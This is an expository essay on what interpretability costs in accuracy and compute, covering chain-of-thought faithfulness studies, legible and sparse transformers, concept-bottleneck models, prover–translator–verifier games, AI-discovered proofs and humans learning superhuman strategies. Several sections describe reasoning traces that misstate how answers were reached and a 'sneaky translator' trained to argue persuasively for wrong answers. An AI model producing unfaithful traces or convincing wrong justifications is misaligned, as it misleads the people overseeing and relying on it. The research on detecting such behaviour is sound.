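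Hidden and written reasoning can also work together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares two versions of a model that runs its layers twice per token, only one of which was also trained to write out its reasoning. That version scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 2.7 to 26.9 points. Some of the gain may come from its additional training, but the result suggests that repeating layers doesn't make written reasoning unnecessary. Such a model still writes a trace, but more of its computation happens between words, where readers can't see it.

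### Readable but not true to the process

A trace can be clear and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. One of Bhambri and colleagues' models, trained on incorrect traces, was asked a question about Haigazian University. Its trace gave a man's work at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the fact needed to answer. The model then gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia, which does not follow from that fact, so the trace left out whatever produced the answer.

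This is possible because a model doesn't have to rely only on the text to reach an answer. While writing each token, it can also use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, and it can do some of the work in a single round of computation. Emmons and colleagues expect traces to be more trustworthy on hard problems, where the model can't succeed without writing out intermediate steps.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in a trace matter. They define the importance of step a, written after the text s, as

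A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the chance that the model ends with its original final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same chance once it has also written a. They estimated each chance by restarting the model 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to wonder whether it had made a mistake. The earlier check changed nothing. The later one uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. On the page, the two steps look equally important.

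Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this threshold in mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B without its long reasoning mode. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying the consequential steps. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of the possible score on traces that ended in wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in right ones. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, and the traces came from small models.

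A hint in the question can make the written reasoning less influential. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about moral conflicts, with or without a hint suggesting the answer. The share of reasoning traces with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. When given the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. This may not hold for other models. When Anwar and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, the share was 15% without a hint and 24% with one.

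A step that changes nothing by this measure may still be necessary. Suppose a model evaluating a long logical expression would work out one part correctly every time. Writing that part down doesn't raise the chance of a right answer, because that chance already included the model doing so, but a wrong value there could ruin the result. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also weakens their conclusion that better models effectively solve more problems before they start writing. With its long reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to succeed from the first step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. But the model still writes out the rest of its reasoning after each restart from the first step, so it may need that reasoning to get the answer.

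Training for monitorability has so far done little to make traces more consequential. In Anwar and colleagues' tests on the science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with at least one consequential passage was 41.9% in the original model and 45.5% after training, a difference well within the margin of error. Because the traces had become longer, the proportion of their text that affected the answer did not rise.

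## Language models built to be readable inside

A clear reasoning trace can leave out whatever produced the answer, so some researchers constrain the model's computation instead of its text. This requirement is far stricter than legible traces or checkable solutions, because the language model itself must be as readable as the one-page loan score. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and nobody has yet built one that fully meets the requirement.

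The usual alternative is to explain an ordinary model after the fact, which is hard to do accurately. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, attribute much of the difficulty to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each unit therefore helps represent several unrelated concepts, so no single label describes what it does.

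*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) mentions two earlier attempts to avoid this problem through model design. A 2022 design made more units understandable with little loss of capability, but it could also hide features. A 2023 design built each word from readable senses and matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Newer designs constrain more of the network.

### Removing most of the connections

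Most language models are *transformers*, networks that alternate attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. They forced most of the weights (the adjustable numbers on the connections between units) to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after every training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

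To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of units and connections, called a *circuit*, that could still do the task to a fixed standard (typically a probability of about 86% for the right choice). The algorithm froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value, so it could not respond to the input. The readability score is the average number of connections in a circuit, and lower is better.

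The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. When Gao and colleagues removed units like these and left the rest of the network intact, the model did much worse on the tasks.

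Another circuit let them predict a mistake. The model detects nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

At equal accuracy in predicting code, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training has more places to put the same number of connections. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training also improved predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

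The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable capability. The low end of that range matches the hundredfold running cost that Jan Leike thought alignment research could bear. Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but about 60 trillion on everything else, including weights scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

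Even with this computing power, the model is not fully understood. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to trace. The main parts of the bracket counter have 283, and supporting parts that the researchers left out of their account add 1,217 more. Somewhat encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

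### Units that act as detectors

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, keeps the connections and changes what the units compute. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, a unit's value has no fixed meaning. In Oskin's legible transformer, the layer computes pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, each meant to show how far some feature is present. It then combines them in two ways:

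- "A and B" is A × B.
- "A and not B" is A × (1 − B).

With A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72. The attention layers use similar operations. Training still determines how later layers use the results.

A reader can interpret A most easily if it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each such number v, which is 0.25 when v is one half and zero at either end. The penalty backfired, and a short calculation shows why. Let μ be the average of v over many inputs and var its variance. The average of v² is μ² + var, so

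average of v(1 − v) = μ − (μ² + var) = μ(1 − μ) − var.

A useful detector that is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A unit that is always 0 also has a penalty of 0 − 0 = 0, so the penalty doesn't favor the detector. A constant output was easier to reach in training, and once a unit is stuck at 0 or 1, further training hardly changes it.

Oskin fixed this with a second penalty, proportional to 1 − var/0.003 when the variance is below 0.003 and zero otherwise. A constant unit receives the full penalty. A detector for something rare avoids it, because a unit that is 1 on only 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The penalty must apply from the first training step to keep units from getting stuck. Another version lets each unit learn its own mixture of a logical operation and an ordinary one.

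The table compares these versions with a conventional model of the same size, whose scores come from Oskin's companion paper, *Legible-by-Construction* (2026). LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. A perplexity of 109 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 109 equally likely options. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, where guessing would score 50%.

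| Model | Feed-forward inputs (A and B) that are clear detectors | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | (does not apply) | 109 | 80.7% |
| Legible, first penalty only | 2% | 240 | 78.2% |
| Legible, with the repair | 25% | 144 | 81.9% |
| Legible, with learned mixtures | 78% | 143 | 80.9% |

Oskin describes the last two models as on a par with the conventional one. They do about as well on grammar, but their perplexity on LAMBADA is about 31% higher, and the version with learned mixtures gets 23.2% of the words right, compared with 25.4% for the conventional model. These models have only 125 million parameters. Oskin trained each version once, so chance could explain part of the difference.

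Longer training gives another reason to doubt that the cost is zero. Two earlier legible models almost matched the conventional one after one pass through the training text, with perplexities of 110 and 116. A second pass lowered the conventional model's perplexity to 78, but the legible models' only to 95 and 98. The legible models were then 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points behind on LAMBADA accuracy, more than half of the 2.1 points that the conventional model had gained from the second pass. Oskin interprets these results as parity too, since they also come from single runs.

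The legible design makes some predictions much easier to explain. Oskin trained another version that discourages units from being active together, with no loss on the language tests. After "The cat is much bigger", it predicts "than", and about 15 components account for most of that prediction. They include a unit that responds to words such as "longer" and "more", and an attention component that draws on "bigger". A conventional model spreads the same prediction over about 1,200 components. For other predictions, even the legible model uses hundreds.

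A clear detector may also detect something nobody can name. In the model with learned mixtures, only 39% of the feed-forward units push the output towards a recognisable category of words. Translating each layer's numbers before reading them raises this to 65%. The 78% in the table is thus a proxy that measures how decisively the model's numbers switch. Oskin did not test whether people can use those numbers to predict what the model will do or to find its errors.

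### Predicting the next word through named concepts

A concept bottleneck language model borrows its design from the image classifiers that predict named features first. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest so far, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

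An ordinary transformer first processes the text and produces a vector. A *concept module* then divides the vector into three parts: k, built from a list of over 33,000 named concepts; u, built from about three times as many concepts that the model learned without names; and r, whatever is left over. Each possible next token y has its own vector w(y), and its score is

score(y) = k·w(y) + u·w(y) + r·w(y).

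Because the score is a sum, a reader can see exactly how much each concept added. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

This makes only the last step readable. A reader might see that a concept such as "contract law" raised the score of the word "clause", but not why the transformer activated that concept. The transformer holds about 96% of the parameters and remains a black box. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the size of the scores, so named concepts alone account for less. Information can also leak through the leftover part r, a side channel like those in image classifiers.

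Removing r forces every prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this but kept r because the loss of capability was too large. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy. Any small capability loss for Steerling therefore applies to the looser design, which keeps r.

The names are also only partly reliable. A language model rated how well each concept's label matched the words it promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. After the main training run, some of the less common concepts never switched on, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Short practice phases improved the model's response to pushing, and in a trial run they barely changed its test scores.

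Madsen and colleagues measured the loss in capability by training small models with and without the concept module, on the same data and over similar ranges of computing power. They report a small, fixed offset between the two. Comparing models of equal size is difficult at this scale because the concept list takes up so many of the parameters, about 89% in their smallest models. The same problem appears in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), where a Steerling-style module enlarges a language model from 4.21 million parameters to 6.07 million.

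The full-size Steerling has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same data. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It correctly answers 44% of a set of school mathematics problems and solves 8.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test.

The 10% gap doesn't measure the effect of readability alone. The smaller training budget could account for much of it. Steerling also fills in hidden tokens in blocks instead of writing one token after another, and its developers hid too many tokens late in the main training run, when its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter. Further training more than reversed that fall. Measuring how much the concept module lowers performance would require a comparison with an ordinary model that has the same data,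 budget and way of generating text.

### What a small loss in prediction is worth

Developers usually compare language models by their *loss*, which measures how little probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. The bank's conversion from extra errors to extra computing power works for loss too. For their ordinary models that write one token after another, Madsen and colleagues found that loss is proportional to C^(−0.060), where C is the computing power used in training. If a readable model's loss is 5% higher, say 3.15 instead of 3.00, and improves at the same rate, catching up takes

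1.05^(1/0.060) ≈ 2.3

times as much computing power. A 2% higher loss takes 1.4 times as much, and a 10% higher loss takes 4.9 times as much.

The same conversion applies to a forecast that Madsen and colleagues present as a success. They used their small concept models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72, about 4% higher. For ordinary models that generate text as Steerling does, the exponent is −0.053, so this difference corresponds to about 2.2 times as much computing power. The difference is a forecasting error, not a measured penalty for readability, but an error this large could mask a penalty equivalent to doubling the training compute.

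## Solving first and explaining afterwards

Training a language model to write checkable solutions has lowered its accuracy, and building one whose internal workings people can understand has taken far more computing power. In both cases, a single system has to find the answer and make it understandable. A developer can instead have one system solve the problem in whatever way works best and another rewrite the solution for a reader. Accuracy can't fall as long as the rewriting never changes the answer.

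### A solver, a translator and a verifier

Kim and Lee turned this idea into a *decoupled prover-verifier game*. They train a *solver* for correct answers alone and then leave it unchanged. Three other players learn around it:

- The *faithful translator* reads a problem and the solver's solution, and writes a proof that should end in the solver's answer.
- The *sneaky translator* also gets the true answer, and writes a convincing proof of a wrong one.
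- The *verifier*, a smaller model, reads a problem and a proof and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

One network plays both translators, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game.

Kim and Lee want every translation to be *faithful*, meaning that it ends with the solver's answer. They also want completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts every correct translation, and soundness, meaning that it rejects every wrong solution.

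Their theorem, like Kirchner and colleagues', concerns an idealised game in which the verifier moves first. By this theorem, the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when faithfulness, completeness and soundness all hold.

The proof is similar to Kirchner and colleagues', except that the solver may be wrong. When it is, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and a sound verifier gives the argument a 0. The translator could raise that score only by changing the answer, but this would lower its reward, because an output that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't.

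This theorem therefore doesn't promise right answers, as the earlier one did. In theory, though, the reader finds out which answers to discard.

The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice supports this only weakly. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and each version's score is measured in standard deviations from the average of the four. A version that changes the solver's answer gets −2, and so does one that scores below average. A version that scores 1.2 standard deviations above average gets 1.2 if the solver was right and −1.2 if it was wrong. With four versions, no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so a persuasive case for a wrong answer loses at most about 1.7, while an unpersuasive one loses 2. The translator therefore still has a reason to make wrong answers look fairly convincing.

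### Accuracy without a test of legibility

Kim and Lee tested their systems on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model with ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

Adding the translator reduced the number of problems solved by one, out of 1,024. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but its prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it. The 56.9% shows only that the translator can copy an answer. Kim and Lee did not test on people whether it can explain one.

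Their sample outputs are only partly reassuring. One problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. Before training, the translator took five wordy steps and finished with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it wrote two short steps, calculated 3 × 42 = 126, and then gave 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version has essentially the same two steps but gives the wrong answer, 126. A reader can tell the right proof from the wrong one only by doing the missing step, which is easy here but might not be in a harder problem.

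The comparison with 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the work, because the single model wrote no working before its proof. A fairer baseline would be a single model that writes private working first and is trained for both correctness and checkability. The models were also all small and old, and the problems were easy.

A user who relies on the verifier also needs to know the share of problems where the answer is right *and* the verifier accepts it, which differs from the score in the table. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right translations and 10% of wrong ones (invented figures). It would then accept about 554 of the 583 right translations and 44 of the 441 wrong ones. The user would get a correct, accepted answer to 54% of the 1,024 problems, down 3 points from the 57% translated correctly, and about one accepted answer in 14 would be wrong. The translation also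 takes computing power. Kim and Lee allowed it up to 2,048 tokens, the same as the solution, so the system may have to write twice as much.

### Mathematicians with proofs they had not read

In 2026, mathematicians ended up dividing the work in the same way. AI systems solved the problems, and people, often with AI help, explained the solutions.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a map can be undone in the neighbourhood of every point, then a single map of the same kind can undo it everywhere. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

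(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Anyone can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it everywhere. For the second point, xy is −3/2, and the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The map can be undone near every point because its *Jacobian determinant*, a formula built from its slopes, always equals −2. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that computer checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement, and adds a check in another proof system, Isabelle.

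None of this explains why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) wrote that it looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had 1,329 nonconstant terms, and all of them vanish, although a polynomial of this size in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

A geometric explanation followed almost at once, and Tao published a more elementary version of it on his blog, What's new, the day after the announcement. A small example shows the main idea. The cubic t(t − 1)(t − 2) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, with t, t − 1 or t − 2 as the linear factor, so multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic can send three different inputs to the same output. But if the linear factor's root is known to be near 0, the factor must be t. Once a condition fixes the scale of the factors and keeps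 their roots apart, the multiplication can be undone locally but not globally.

Alpöge's map is this multiplication, restricted to a three-dimensional slice and written in different coordinates. Tao could show by calculation that three free numbers describe the slice, but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. The counterexample was known to be correct before anyone could explain it, and a small part of it is still unexplained.

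The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went through several rounds of simplification. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a certain kind of logical formula true. It holds that, for some fixed c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's method has an exponent of at most a constant times

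n log log n / √(log n).

This shrinks towards zero when divided by n, so as n grows it eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the paper came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs the same week, aiming for simplicity rather than the best bound.

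That choice gives up some capability for a simpler proof. Any exponent that shrinks relative to n refutes the hypothesis, so the simpler proof is enough for readers who only want to know that the hypothesis is false. They would still have to read the harder paper to get the fastest algorithm.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that they used OpenAI's Astra model extensively but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. Their paper proves the same theorem with a new argument, so it helps people see why the hypothesis is false but doesn't necessarily explain how OpenAI's model reached the result.

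### What people still have to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. A programmer might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a different mistake could make a theorem much easier to prove than the intended one.

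Checking a theorem's statement can be far less work than understanding its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but stating the theorem takes only one or two. Other statements take much more work to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its Lean statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The mathematician behind the Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic of these definitions.

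The code may also prove less than the paper. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

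Even when the statements match, the readable proof and the checked proof may be different arguments. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, cites work in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean version does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. If they are right, a mathematician could master the paper without understanding the proof the computer checked.

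### The cost in time

Machine-checked proofs let mathematicians keep the solver's full ability but leave people with the work of understanding its output. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that mathematicians could do many new things, some of them practical, with the ideas in all 372 October results once they understood them. The day after the release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

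Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson writes on his blog that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra for the two main properties of one component, it put them together from claims scattered through the text. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the paper and got one, and he wonders why OpenAI, whose model had done the solving, hadn't done the same. A good part of the paper's obscurity therefore came from careless writing, which a second model could reduce with little effort.

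Readable accounts appeared within a day of the Jacobian counterexample, within days of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result and within two weeks of the Unique Games result. These cases were favourable because all three problems were famous and had experts waiting. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a readable paper, and there may be nobody who wants to write one for an obscure result.

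People can also explain a result before they publish it. Four mathematicians used AI to find a strategy for disproving the HRT conjecture, a claim about shifted copies of a function, then wrote the final argument by hand with a readable overview. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) praised this as responsible use. Readers got the explanation with the result, but presumably later than they could have gotten the result alone.

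The need for human understanding limits the pace of work however good the solver becomes. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes their own mathematical work about 50% more productive, although it often does in minutes what used to take hours. At that rate, work takes two-thirds of the time it once did. Even if the automated tasks now took no time at all, they would have made up only a third of the original work. The rest includes choosing what to prove, reorganising the argument and understanding it. That share isn't fixed, and dynomight expects that mathematicians could go a lot faster with a person still involved if they changed how they work.

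### When translation fails

Some answers have no short explanation for a translator to find. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each combination of ten yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits. Fewer than one rule in a thousand therefore has a description even 1% shorter than the full list of answers. Useful rules are rarely this patternless, but a true theorem or a strong chess move may still have no reason that fits on a page. When nobody has found a short explanation, as with the Riemann proof now, it is hard to tell whether none exists or people haven't looked long enough.

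Like other prover-verifier training, the method also needs problems with known answers. Developers could train the translator on such problems and then use it on questions nobody can settle, but they would have no direct way to find out whether its proofs were still checkable on those questions. For example, the translator could argue as fluently for a wrong forecast that a borrower will default as for a right one.

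A translation can also justify an answer without describing how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. This does no harm in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the theorem however it was found, but it matters a great deal when a bank refuses a loan. Suppose the solver turned an applicant down because of her postcode, and the translator writes that her income is low. Her income may be low, and a loan officer who checks the letter will find no error. But if she comes back with a better-paid job and the same address, the bank will refuse her again. To give her the real reason, the bank has to constrain the system that makes the decision and accept whatever accuracy a readable model loses on the bank's data.

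## Whether the cost grows as systems become more capable

A bank that requires a readable model may lose only a little accuracy today, but that loss could become large in five years. Black-box models keep improving, while the time and memory a loan officer has for understanding a model stay about the same.

### When people can't follow the best strategy

Requiring human-understandable outputs starts to reduce a system's performance only once the system can find strategies that people can't follow and that work better than the ones they can.

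In an invented example, a system plays a game by following rules, and more computing power lets it find strategies with more rules. The best strategy with k rules wins 100 − 100/k per cent of games. People can understand strategies with at most 20 rules.

| Most rules the system can handle | Wins, no requirement | Wins, people must follow | Cost in points | Cost if people learn to follow 40 rules |
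|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 97.5% | 95% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 95% | 4.5 | 2 |

The understandable strategy's score levels off at 95% while the unconstrained strategy's score keeps rising. The gap between them can never exceed 5 points, because no strategy can win more than 100% of games. But in the last row, the understandable strategy loses ten times as many games as the unconstrained one.

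The last column shows how much the result depends on the assumption that people's limit stays fixed. The example also assumes that the system finds the best 20-rule strategy as soon as it can handle 20 rules. Real searches are less effective, so extra computing power can also raise the understandable score, as newer search methods have done for decision trees.

Some results fit the argument. Readable models had nearly caught up with XGBoost on many tabular datasets, but foundation models then outperformed both on small ones. Checkability training failed when Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier far too weak for its prover. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that weaker AI systems can successfully supervise one 400 Elo points stronger 51.7% of the time in a debating game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. These rates fall further as the supervised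 system gets stronger.

Noise in the data limits how far an understandable model can fall behind a more capable one. If no model could predict more than 94% of loan outcomes from a bank's records, a scorecard that gets 92% right can never be more than 2 points behind a black-box model, however capable that model becomes. This limit holds only if both models use the same records. A more capable system might also use letters or transaction histories that a scorecard can't process, and then the best possible accuracy would rise.

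### People can learn strategies they would not have found

No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By the Elo formula, a person rated 1,285 points below the program would win about one game in 1,600. But a person who can't find a move may still be able to follow it once someone shows it to them.

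*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,155 people. Players chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. A player who avoids losses can earn up to 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while a player who first accepts three losses can earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. Of 600 people who played in all-human groups, only one discovered the second strategy, whereas a small learning program discovered it in under five minutes.

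The researchers also set up 15 groups in which three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. The four later generations were all human, and each person could watch a player from the generation before. In 9 of the 15 groups, the strategy survived to the last generation. Between about 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation also described the strategy in words.

This strategy fits in one sentence, though, and the researchers had designed the task so that people could learn it. People can follow some strategies they could not find themselves, but in pilot experiments they could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves.

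Professional Go players seem to have raised the limit on how much complexity they can handle. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, after the program AlphaGo had beaten a top professional, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals now play positions more like those of Go engines, but handle them less well. In balanced positions, the professionals' error rate climbs steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' seems to stay low.

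In chess, however, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) found in *Computers and chess masters* that neural-network engines had not significantly improved the best players' decisions. They analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players up to 2021. They contrast this result with research on Go, where decision quality rose by about two percentage points within two years of a free engine's release. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to such an engine, did not improve significantly.

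### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong matches between the system's internal calculations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Their study is the best direct evidence on whether people can catch up with a superhuman system.

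They found the concepts in four steps.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions is something AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had examined. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the network's internal numbers at the same step of the good line and a worse one. They looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Such a vector represents something that the good plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that a good plan avoids.
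3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild v from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. A concept stayed only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

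At these rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would remain. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the other 98% are not necessarily beyond human understanding.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

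| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula applied to their results gives at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain than the reported standard error implies.

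It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Studying the solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. No control group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, which would have helped rule this out. The student programs did have such a comparison, and they learned much more from the concept positions than from the random ones.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. Without it, White would be losing. A strong player can follow this once shown, but Schut and colleagues found it difficult to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but this doesn't show that they could explain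 them.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to Leela, but nobody appears to have repeated the teaching experiment. Even if the result holds up, a bank can't assume that its loan officers would learn from an opaque model as readily as world champions learn from a chess engine.

### Whether stronger systems explain themselves better

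If stronger systems also explained themselves better, the cost might stay flat or even fall. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it. If the verdict changes, the edit shows something the decision depends on. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size, and larger models more often edited the words people had marked as evidence. The trend has to level off because eight more doublings would add 96 points, and a success rate can't exceed 100%.

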